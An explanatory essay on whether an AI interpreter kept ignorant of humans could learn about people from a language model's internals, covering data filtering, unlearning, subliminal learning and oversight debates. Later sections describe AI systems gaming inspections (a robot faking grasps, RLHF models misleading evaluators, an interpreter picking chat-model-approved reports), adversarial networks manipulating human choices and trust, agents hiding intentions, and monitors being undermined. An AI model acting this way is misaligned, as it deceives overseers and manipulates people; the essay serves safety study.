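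According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, auditors using the new method found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, even without access to the target model's training data. Auditors without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected it with the model's other habits.

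This is some of the clearest evidence that an interpreter can learn a fact from a network's internals. The study was fictional, so the auditor could not have learned its contents from ordinary reading. The researchers also chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor because it did not know the published research that introduced the target. The fact concerned what evaluators supposedly approve of, which is the kind of knowledge that matters most in the transit audit.

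However, the auditor had a lot of help. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it already contained the information from the fictional study. The auditor could also interpret an explanation that mentioned "known reward model biases" because it already had the concept of a preference. It used existing concepts to learn a new fact, but an AI with no knowledge of humans would have to acquire those concepts.

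#### What would happen without human concepts

An early version of the method gives some idea of what two networks that know nothing about people might do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried training without the warm start, and in some runs the text became garbled even though reconstruction improved. The verbalizer was passing information about the activations to the reconstructor in a form that people could not read. Networks that had never seen English could presumably develop a code in the same way. A third network might use that code to predict what a language model would write next, even if nobody had labelled a feature "flattery".

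The finished method seems to work differently, because paraphrasing an explanation, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the quality of reconstruction only slightly. The information must therefore lie mostly in the words' ordinary meanings, and a reader who didn't understand them would miss it. A verbalizer can sometimes write a passable label for a sparse-autoencoder feature too, as Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia, which hosts features and their labels. They call their test very unscientific and don't know why the labeling works.

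A language model can thus act as a partial dictionary for its own activations. An AI interpreter that had not learned English could not read the dictionary, but scientific training might teach it enough to start, because many mathematics problems come from textbooks and use notation that language models have also learned. An interpreter that could run the model might prompt it, in that notation, to describe flattery as a game between a sender and a receiver. The model has learned about both games and people, so its output could supply the connection between them that the interpreter lacked. Developers could make this harder by training the interpreter in a notation that no human text uses.

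### An experiment that would test the question directly

None of these experiments used an interpreter that began without knowledge of people. The chess study did something somewhat similar when it tested an earlier version of AlphaZero, but that version already played chess. A direct test would train an AI on mathematics, simulated physics and other material without human content, have it interpret a language model, and measure how well it predicted people before and after.

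The AI could not read questions in English, so the experimenters would have to test it another way. They could show it a conversation as a list of tokens and have it pick which of two replies a person wrote. But it might do well by learning only how tokens follow one another. A harder test could use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The experimenters can express offers and responses entirely in numbers. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse low ones. An interpreter that learned to predict the refusals would have connected something in the language model with behaviour outside text. The experimenters would have to tell it that the players were the same kind of thing as the writers, which would give it a small clue about what the tokens refer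 to.

For *n* human responses *y*ᵢ to situations *x*ᵢ, the average gain in bits is

*G* = (1/*n*) Σ log₂ [*p*(after) / *p*(before)],

where *p*(before) and *p*(after) are the probabilities that the interpreter gave to the actual response *y*ᵢ before and after studying the model. If it gave every actual response a probability of 0.5 before and 0.6 afterwards, *G* would be about 0.26. The interpreter should receive no feedback on its answers, or it could learn about people from the test itself.

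A gain could have several causes, so the experimenters would also need to have identical copies of the interpreter study other things for the same amount of time.

| What the copy studies | What comparing it with the main interpreter would show |
|---|---|
| A similar network trained on machine-generated text | Whether the gain came from practice at interpreting networks |
| The human text that trained the language model | Whether internals teach more or less than the text does |
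| Only the language model's outputs | Whether weights and activations add anything |
| The language model, with 10 or 100 features already labelled | How much a few labels help |

An ordinary interpreter that already understands English should also take the tests, to check that the tests can detect knowledge of people. The experimenters should remove the language model before the final test so that the interpreter being studied can't answer by running it. They could then test that interpreter once with its notes and original weights, and once with its updated weights and no notes, to find out whether any knowledge it gained is in the notes or the weights.

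If studying the language model didn't improve the AI interpreter's understanding of people, the interpreter might simply be bad at interpretability. To check for this, it should also have to predict what happens when someone switches off parts of the language model, including parts that handle arithmetic. If it did this well and still learned nothing about people, the obstacle would probably be working out what the model's representations refer to. Even then, a larger interpreter might succeed.

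The hardest part would be training a capable AI on material with no trace of people, since filtering human content out of training data is imperfect. An easier version could replace people with simple programs that write to one another in an invented language and have odd habits, such as granting any request that arrives twice. A language model would learn from their messages, and an interpreter that had never encountered the programs would study the model and then try to predict their behavior. The experimenters would know every habit in advance. They could also vary how much arithmetic and physics the programs wrote about, to measure how much shared science helps the interpreter.

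## Experiments on models from which knowledge was withheld

Researchers have trained language models with a subject missing, usually a branch of biology or medicine, and then tested how easily the missing knowledge came back. Their main aim was to keep dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can download. The results also bear on the retention premise, that an interpreter can keep what it learns about people and apply it elsewhere. But biology differs from knowledge of people, so some of the results apply better than others.

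### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept those with too few matches, which were about 92% of the total.
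2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the remaining 8% and removed those it judged to be on the subject.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. Each model then trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where a model had to rate each answer separately. Their scores on other subjects hardly changed. Anyone could score 46% on the original four-option test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A test of whether an AI is ignorant of people would also need to rule out such shortcuts.

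O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models that had learned the subject normally and then had it suppressed resisted for less than a tenth as long. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles undid the suppression, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

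This suggests that ignorance present from the start is fairly durable, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a human-ignorant AI. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not a very large amount. An interpreter that kept learning from language models could process far more over its working life.

Knowledge of people is also much harder to separate from other knowledge. The strict filter removed only 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A filter that removed every document containing evidence about people would leave almost nothing, since even a page about cheese shows what its author enjoys and expects readers to find interesting.

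O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In earlier studies by other teams, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Some knowledge of people is precise, such as the size of offer that most players refuse in the ultimatum game. A sense of what pleases a reader is more like a tendency, and a model could learn it from almost any text.

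### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

Filtering changes what a model's weights contain, but a model can also use information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the questions once without the abstracts and once with them. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, even though their weights hadn't changed and thousands of steps of training had failed to restore the missing knowledge.

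An interpreter is in a similar position. The weights, activations and sample texts it studies are all input, and so are its own notes when it rereads them. Suppose it learns that people judge a report more kindly after a compliment, and then has to report its findings to human inspectors. It can use what it learned even if its weights never change. Keeping such knowledge durably out of the weights would protect the next job, provided the notes don't carry over, but would do little to protect the current one.

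The comparison is limited because the filtered models had the concepts needed to understand the facts they lacked. They could read English and knew ordinary biology, and the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A list of activations is much less helpful than an abstract, so the result applies to an interpreter ignorant of humans only once the interpreter has produced an explanation it understands.

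Developers can make supplied facts harder to use through circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its processing of a chosen subject becomes scrambled. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained this way had difficulty answering even when given the abstract, and that the method worked well in combination with filtering. But no model they tested resisted further training and supplied facts together, and an interpreter that learned on the job would receive both. Circuit breaking would also interfere with the interpreter's work, because an AI that could not process information about people could hardly explain the features that concern them.

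### Later filtering experiments

A filter can be more precise if it removes individual words instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medicine, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect as a slowdown. If training on filtered text with an amount of computing *C* leaves a model as bad at predicting medical text as unfiltered training with a smaller amount *C*′, then

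slowdown = *C* / *C*′.

For the largest model, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, compared with more than 7,000 times for removing tokens. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions another study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights. Developers can also actively suppress the knowledge while a model is first learning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER* with a model of a billion weights. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it then needed over 20 times as much medical text as it would have needed after filtering alone.

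Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B to decide which tokens were medical. Language models labelled its features and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it weakly activated one and stood next to a token already marked. The researchers then trained a smaller classifier on the results. Developers could look for tokens about people in the same way, but many would be hard to recognise. Unlike "catheter", which is a medical word almost anywhere, "actually" reveals something about people only when it is used to correct someone.

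A model can also learn a surprising amount from the little text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. A scientific AI trained on textbooks might similarly learn about people from remarks about what students find confusing. The researchers warn that larger models might need only a few examples that slip through a filter or appear in the prompt, in which case the favourable trend could reverse.

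A filtered model may also detect the gap in its own knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate medical tokens from others, and the probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse other questions. The researchers think it was separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Developers might use this to train a human-ignorant interpreter to refer unfamiliar features to a person. It would probably refer too many, though, because the filtered models were worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. An interpreter might similarly fail to distinguish a feature for table manners from one for blackmail.

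Even perfect filtering would not guarantee that the missing subject was hard for the model to learn later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows this using the mutual information between the excluded documents, *D*, and the trained weights, *W*. If nothing from *D* entered training, and the remaining documents were drawn independently of *D*, then *I*(*D*; *W*) = 0. The weights then hold no information about the excluded documents, but the permitted data may still have taught the model skills that make the subject easy to learn. If the subject is people, game theory might be one of those skills.

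### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

An interpreter would rarely find a language model's knowledge of people in one place. It would more likely find fragments, such as a slight preference for one word over another in a certain kind of dialogue. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can combine such fragments. Its motivation was the case where developers delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave hints from which a model could infer it.

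In their main example, the researchers hid the identity of a city. They called Paris "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict the distance and direction between it and known cities. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, and added small errors to the distances so that the model could not rely on exact matches with memorised figures. One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres.

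A few such distances are enough to locate a city. Let *u* and *v* be arrows of length 1 that point from the centre of the Earth to two cities. If *d* is the distance between the cities along the surface, and *R* is the Earth's radius of about 6,371 kilometres, then

*u*·*v* = cos(*d*/*R*).

The distance to Sydney gives *u*·*v* ≈ −0.88, which limits the unknown city to a circle on the globe. Distances to three suitably placed cities give three equations for the three coordinates of *u*, which are enough to locate the city.

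GPT-3.5 received neither the formula nor any instruction to identify the city. It trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. The other four were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers then removed the examples and asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people commonly ate there. Over ten training runs, the models consistently gave the right answers more often than they gave those same answers to questions about the other hidden cities, which served as the baseline. They answered without writing out any reasoning.

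GPT-3.5 already had information about where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect a new name with a familiar place. An interpreter with no knowledge of humans would have no comparable set of human concepts to which it could connect its fragments of information. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an AI from which developers had deleted one fact about people than about one that had never learned any.

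Two of the other tasks are closer to the interpreter's position, because they require only mathematics that a scientific AI would understand, namely probabilities and functions. Models trained on individual coin flips could report that a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could state the function that connected them, such as dividing by three and rounding down. With enough records of people's responses to offers of different sizes, the AI might infer the refusal rate in the same way, without knowing what an offer was.

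The models did much worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the biased coins. A model can use a fact stated plainly in its prompt, as the biology experiment showed, but GPT-3.5 had to train on scattered hints before it could combine them. This suggests that keeping an interpreter's weights fixed would prevent some learning. Fixed weights are weak protection, however, because an interpreter would ordinarily be able to reason in writing about the hints, which the researchers didn't let the models do. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 in preliminary tests with hints in the prompt.

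Even with training, the inferences were unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated patterns. Later experiments found that models can make other kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that was trained to choose risky options and then described itself as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier in their training to draw conclusions about examples of behaviour they receive later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to answer with nineteenth-century bird names and began to behave in other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

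In the experiment with bird names, the model inferred from a narrow habit in some text what kind of author would have it. An interpreter would have to do something similar to learn about people. But the model already knew about the nineteenth century, so it only had to recognise the author's period, not imagine an author for the first time.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can acquire a trait from another by training on data that never mentions the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

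1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of these lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. In successful runs, it says "cat" much more often than before.

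One explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. In simplified form, suppose both start from weights *θ*, and that the teacher's love of cats amounts to a small change *a*, so that its weights are *θ* + *a*. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Ja*, where *J* is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

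*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Ja*,

where *η* is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is *s*·*a* = *η*|*Ja*|², which cannot be negative. So when the student imitates the teacher's numbers, its weights also tend to move towards the teacher's, and some of the love of cats may come with them. If the student started from different weights, the same change *a* could mean something quite different to it.

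*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the two models must share the internal structures that turn a bias into a slight shift in the numbers. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated families of language models. For example, after training on numbers from a Qwen model biased toward tigers, OLMo named the tiger 6% of the time, down from 11%.

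Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between different models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, although it was usually much weaker. They trained many students on numbers from animal-loving teachers, and control students on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control, and the typical gain among those students.

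| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

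The first four rows are for Pythia models. Shared starting weights therefore help a great deal but don't seem to be strictly necessary.

The effect can also be fragile. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student model that had learned to like wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the student's weights instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues got transfer when adjusting all the weights of a smaller model, so whether the effect disappears may depend on the model or the training settings.

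### Training an interpreter on another model's activations

A human-ignorant interpreter would not normally share starting weights with the language model it studies, so the strongest form of subliminal learning should not occur. But developers could cause it by accident if they made the language model by training a copy of the interpreter on human text, which they might do so that the interpreter could study a familiar design. The interpreter and the language model would then be related in the same way as the student and teacher in subliminal learning.

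The number experiments also differ from how an interpreter would probably learn. Each number in a list is a single choice by the teacher, whereas an interpreter that has to predict a language model's behaviour might receive the probability of every possible next token. In a similar setup, Tang and colleagues had the student write ordinary text, removed mentions of the teacher's favourite animal, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and models with different starting weights did about as well as identical ones.

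Much of this transfer came through the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. The text did not mention bears, but the teacher still gave the word "bear" a higher probability than an ordinary model would, and the student could learn from that. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained in one test between two sizes of Pythia.

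Removing texts about people from an interpreter's training would therefore not be enough to keep it from learning about them. A language model gives some probability to "thanks" and "sorry" even in passages where neither word appears, and those probabilities contain information about how people write. Activations are at least as informative, because the language model computes its probabilities from them. But they are harder to use, and the experiments with probabilities don't show how much an interpreter would learn from activations.

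It is less clear whether an interpreter could acquire a new concept in this way. Every student in the animal experiments was a language model that had already learned about animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies could not establish whether a student had acquired the teacher's preference or only the preferred concept. In either case, training may only have strengthened something the student already had, which could not happen in an interpreter with no concept of flattery.

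Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that a student's existing knowledge matters. A student taken from step 2,000 of 143,000 in its training acquired almost nothing from teachers with strong preferences, while students from step 4,000 onwards could acquire the preference. However, the early student was bad at language in general, whereas a scientific AI would be highly capable and lack only knowledge of people. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also mentions that students can acquire abilities, including the ability to predict the outputs of a network with random weights, which no prior concept could have helped with.

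A leak of this kind would be hard to test for. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that student models sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Developers who checked an interpreter only for knowledge of flattery might therefore miss that it had learned something about gratitude.

### Erasing knowledge after training

If an AI cannot avoid learning about people, its developers might try to erase that knowledge afterwards, either from the interpreter or from the language model before the interpreter studies it.

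In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores individual facts. They gave BERT, an early model, sentences with a missing word, such as the capital of a country, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. A few neurons seemed to express each fact, and the researchers used them to try to update or erase it.

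When a first version of this work appeared in 2021, Hubinger hoped that a larger-scale version could remove all the relevant knowledge from a model. Developers could then make sure that a microscope AI was not modelling humans, and people could more safely use it to learn about other subjects.

Other researchers objected that the evidence was weak. Suppressing the neurons for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 40%, so much of the information was clearly still available to the model. They added that the experiments had not ruled out other functions for those neurons. Hubinger accepted much of this criticism, though he thought that finding even part of where a fact is stored would be progress.

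The other objection was that someone would have to list everything the model should not know about people, then delete it all without breaking the rest of the network. That list has no obvious end. Unlike the fact that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan, knowledge of how people respond to praise affects predictions about letters, job interviews, novels and much else. Erasing such knowledge would also defeat the purpose of studying the model if the interpreter was looking for signs of deception, because the features involved in deceiving people would be among the first removed.

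Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, has since become a large field, but it has not solved this problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between a model that no longer reveals some knowledge, one in which the knowledge is weaker, and one that has truly forgotten it. Most common methods achieve only the first, and the survey describes true forgetting as an open challenge. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, restoring medical knowledge took about 13 times as much further training after token filtering as after unlearning.

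Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), concludes that tests on models are not yet enough to establish that knowledge is gone once a system also has external memory and continues to learn. An interpreter would be an especially difficult case because it might keep notes and be trained on new language models. If, after each job, its developers suppressed what it had learned about people, the next job could revive that knowledge. They would do better to save a copy of its weights before each job and restore it afterwards, since that removes everything training added to the weights without anyone having to list it.

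## What a leak would do to the safety case

Restoring an interpreter's saved weights after each job protects the next job, but a leak could already do damage during the current one. Whether it does depends on why the developers wanted the AI to be ignorant about humans. The reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models* concern audits, manipulation, other bugs, mind crime and unexpected agents, and each fails at a different point. It also depends on how the interpreter gains from the language model, which it could do by reading and writing explanations of the model, copying parts of it into its own network, or running it as a tool.

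### Independent audits

The argument about audits depends on the AI not knowing what looks good to its inspectors. An AI could make the argument fail by learning what wins approval, even without knowing that the approval comes from people.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that did something like this in 2017. Researchers used people's judgements of its behaviour to train it to grasp objects, but it learned to put its gripper between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. It could learn this by repeating movements that had earned approval, without a concept of an evaluator. DeepMind (2017) reports that the same method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 pieces of human feedback, which is at most about 900 bits if each piece was a choice between two options.

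Training for approval can have a similar effect on language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. The researchers used reading questions and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and recruited expert evaluators to judge the answers. They then counted how often the evaluators accepted each version's answers to questions that both versions got wrong. They conclude that the training led the model to mislead people. But this model had already learned from human text, so the robot is better evidence that a system can mislead people while knowing nothing about them.

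Developers could therefore lose the independent audit without showing their AI a language model, by training it on the inspectors' verdicts. They could lose some of it without any training. In the earlier transit example, one bad design in ten passed inspection. Suppose a system can produce only bad designs for a certain city, and its owners keep asking for new ones until one passes. If each design independently has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance that one passes within *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% for ten attempts.

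A language model would make this worse by letting the interpreter choose among its own drafts before anyone inspected them. The interpreter could write ten versions of a report, have a chat model rate them, and submit the highest-rated one. This requires access to the chat model but almost no understanding of it. If the interpreter had copied the relevant part of the model, it could do the same after losing access.

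Reading is a harder route, because the interpreter would have to identify in its notes which features raise approval and then realise that its own inspectors respond to the same things. The auditors who discovered Claude Haiku 3.5's hidden motive managed something similar, but they already understood English.

Interpretability has one advantage over transit design. If an interpreter claims that a feature makes certain tokens more likely, its operators can switch the feature off and measure the result, and wording the report to please them won't change what they measure. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about audits that have to rely on human judgement because there is no independent measure. An interpreter's claims about structure and function would therefore remain fairly easy to audit even if it had learned a great deal about people. Its labels would be more vulnerable, since people have to judge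 whether "flattery" is a better name for a feature than "politeness".

### Manipulation

Influencing people in a simple game takes little data about them. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to predict people's choices in a gambling task. This kind of network carries a memory from one step to the next. They used data from 101 people and built in no specific assumptions about how people learn.

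Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same kind of network to steer people. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, a second network, the adversary, set which squares would earn a reward. It was meant to make people prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

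Training the adversary on real people would have taken too long, so the researchers trained a recurrent network on the choices of 484 people and let the adversary practise on that network. Then 157 new people played against the adversary and chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected with no preference. The adversary tended to place rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player rarely saw them.

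The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard mathematical rule for learning from rewards. A human-ignorant AI could know this rule, so the comparison suggests how much it could influence people's choices with abstract knowledge alone. In simulated games against the network that imitated people, the Q-learning adversary got the network to choose the target square 58.1% of the time, while the adversary trained on human data reached 76.4%. Abstract knowledge therefore produced about a third of the gain over chance, and the rest depended on data about people. This suggests that keeping an AI ignorant of people would make a real difference, at least when its abstract knowledge is limited to this one theory.

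In another experiment, each participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could share some with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the shared amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It had no concept of trust, but it had learned to win people's trust and exploit it by practising on a network trained on 232 people's play.

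An adversary can also work without information about the particular person it faces. In a test of attention, participants had to press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one. An adversary that chose the order of the shapes in advance raised the average number of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7.

These were narrow tasks with a few possible moves, and the adversaries needed records of people doing the same tasks. An interpreter might generate substitute records by running a language model as a simulated player. If it copied the model, it could keep simulating players later. Reading an explanation would be much less direct, because the interpreter would have to work out which features corresponded to which moves.

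Persuading an operator to grant access to a computer system is a more open-ended problem. The interpreter would need to know who controls access, what that person believes, and which messages it can send. A language model trained on public text might help with the wording but would rarely contain the facts about that person.

An AI's ignorance of people offers even less protection against it hiding its activity. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) shows how an agent can learn to hide its intentions without explicitly modelling an observer or interacting with one. The method is based on how much information the agent's behaviour reveals about its goal, which an AI could understand from information theory alone.

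### Wrong objectives and threats

The other risks from bugs depend on what a system is trying to achieve. Kumar and Garrabrant fear that an AI might pursue human preferences with the sign reversed. That could happen only if its objective included something about human preferences, and a note that people dislike embarrassment doesn't add them to the objective. If developers meant to reward an interpreter for predicting a feature's activations but got the sign wrong, it would make the worst predictions it could, whatever its notes contained about people.

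Copying is more worrying because it might transfer preferences as well as knowledge. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors changed which activities it preferred, so a circuit taken from such a model could affect an interpreter's preferences. Training on such a model's outputs could have a similar effect, as in the experiments with animal-loving teacher models.

Developers could also make the interpreter's objective depend on human preferences, by rewarding explanations that human graders like. Reading about people would then give the interpreter more ways to pursue that objective.

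The argument about threats also requires the interpreter to care about human values. If it only knows what people value, an outsider can't influence it by threatening those things. That knowledge might make the interpreter better at threatening people itself, which is a reason to worry about manipulation.

### Mind crime and unexpected agents

Mind crime depends on which computations take place, so if running a language model can produce something that suffers, an interpreter that runs it many times may do harm even if it learns nothing about people. Interpreting a large model could take many runs. Testing a million features on 1,000 passages each would mean processing a billion passages. Some experiments also deliberately strengthen representations of distress, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the "desperate" vector. Whether a language model can suffer is an open question, and the vector's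 effect on the model's output doesn't answer it.

The AI interpreter is responsible only for the runs it adds, because ordinary users already run the model and human interpreters would have to run it too. An interpreter that only read the weights would add the least. Copying circuits might be the hardest to monitor, because they would run inside the interpreter.

Arbital treats preventing mind crime and preventing manipulation as separate goals that partly overlap. For mind crime, it proposes a "nonperson predicate", a test that approves a computation only if it is certainly not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider, leave no loopholes, and still approve enough harmless computations for the AI to work. A catalogue of features and labels would presumably pass, but a detailed simulation of someone who wrote part of the training text might not.

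The risk of unexpected agents also comes from what a system computes. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that predicting a reasoner that plans can turn into a search through possible reasoners, some of which would have goals of their own. Chess players have goals, so predicting them accurately could create the same problem even if the system knew nothing else about people.

An interpreter that catalogues features has little need for such a search. An interpreter that must predict a language model's every output needs it more, because the model itself predicts writers who have goals. If the interpreter copied the model, it would also acquire any agent-like parts the model had developed, but if it only ran the model, those parts would stay outside it and operators could watch the messages between the two systems. Even a large leak would only slightly weaken this part of Kumar and Garrabrant's case,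 which they considered a small part.

### What an overseer can tell apart

Garrabrant later came to think that the 2019 post had left out his strongest reason for avoiding human models. In a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, he explained what he now meant by saying that modelling humans was close to manipulating them. He now worried mainly that someone inspecting the system would be unable to tell the two apart, rather than that the system might slide from one into the other.

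If developers forbid all thought about humans, an overseer has to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, which Garrabrant guessed might be possible after twenty years of serious work. If the system may think about people for legitimate purposes, the overseer has to tell legitimate thoughts from manipulative ones, and Garrabrant had no hope of doing that for a very capable system.

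Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an interpreter's activations are related to human behaviour. The alarm could become unreliable before the interpreter learned anything dangerous. A feature for gratitude is related to human behaviour, so the alarm might sound whenever the interpreter examined that feature, even if the interpreter treated it as a meaningless list of numbers. The operators would have to ignore such alarms during interpretability work or keep the interpreter away from the features that caused them. Of all the reasons for keeping an AI ignorant, this kind of monitoring may be the easiest to undermine, because studying the language model could be enough.

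Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. He objected that avoiding human models would mean giving up human oversight of how a system thinks. Developers can reward a system only for its results, or they can also judge its reasoning. Shah accepted during the conversation that feedback on reasoning reveals more about the people who give it. He suggested that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, a figure he said he had made up, while it might give a sales system 1% more. He still thought this kind of oversight could greatly increase safety.

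Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different risks. A system that must learn to reason without human guidance may think in alien ways people cannot follow, while one that learns from human guidance is hard to keep away from human models. He didn't claim to know which risk was larger and wanted researchers to study both.

Shah also objected, in comments on the 2019 post, that an AI with little information about what people want would be much less useful. He described building an AI as choosing one behaviour from a vast number of possibilities. Each bit of this information halves the number that remain, so 20 bits would leave about one in a million. An AI with many of these bits would have a good human model. He therefore favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering where possible, but thought that keeping it ignorant of people was unlikely to succeed as an overall safety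 plan.

This objection is particularly strong for interpretability, because recognising deception in a model takes some knowledge of people. An interpreter that knew nothing about humans could describe the model's mechanisms, but people would have to judge which ones were deceptive.

Shah also thought the protection would weaken as systems became more capable. An AI somewhat more capable than people might be unable to trick them if it knew little about them. A vastly more capable AI with its own goals would have reason to study its surroundings, including people, and could learn quickly. Keeping language models away from such a system might only delay its learning about people. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever. He hoped a system ignorant of humans could produce some technology that made the next stage safer.

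### Whether safety should depend on hidden facts

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano is sceptical even of relying on an AI's ignorance of humans to make it answer questions honestly. He argues that some leakage seems inevitable because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A language model's weights reveal an unusual amount of this information.

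Christiano is uneasy about even moderate leakage, though he allows that it might be fine. He thinks partial knowledge about people may help an AI predict what a human would say without helping it to be honest, so training could produce a mixture of prediction and honest answers. The same problem would arise for an interpreter that had to explain features to human graders, and a language model would be an excellent source of information about what the graders expected to hear.

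Christiano's phrase "security through obscurity" comes from computer security, where it describes a system that is safe only until attackers discover its method. A well-designed cipher remains safe even then, as long as they lack the key. Human psychology is a fixed set of facts, so it is more like the method than the key. A capable AI may eventually work it out, and nobody can replace it after a leak. Christiano sees more promise in training processes that include other AI systems and become too complex for the AI to predict. He compares this to hiding a key or giving the defender more computing power.

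He strongly prefers methods that work even if an AI understands people well. But he concedes that hiding information about humans invalidates some of his arguments that the problem is hard, and that he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

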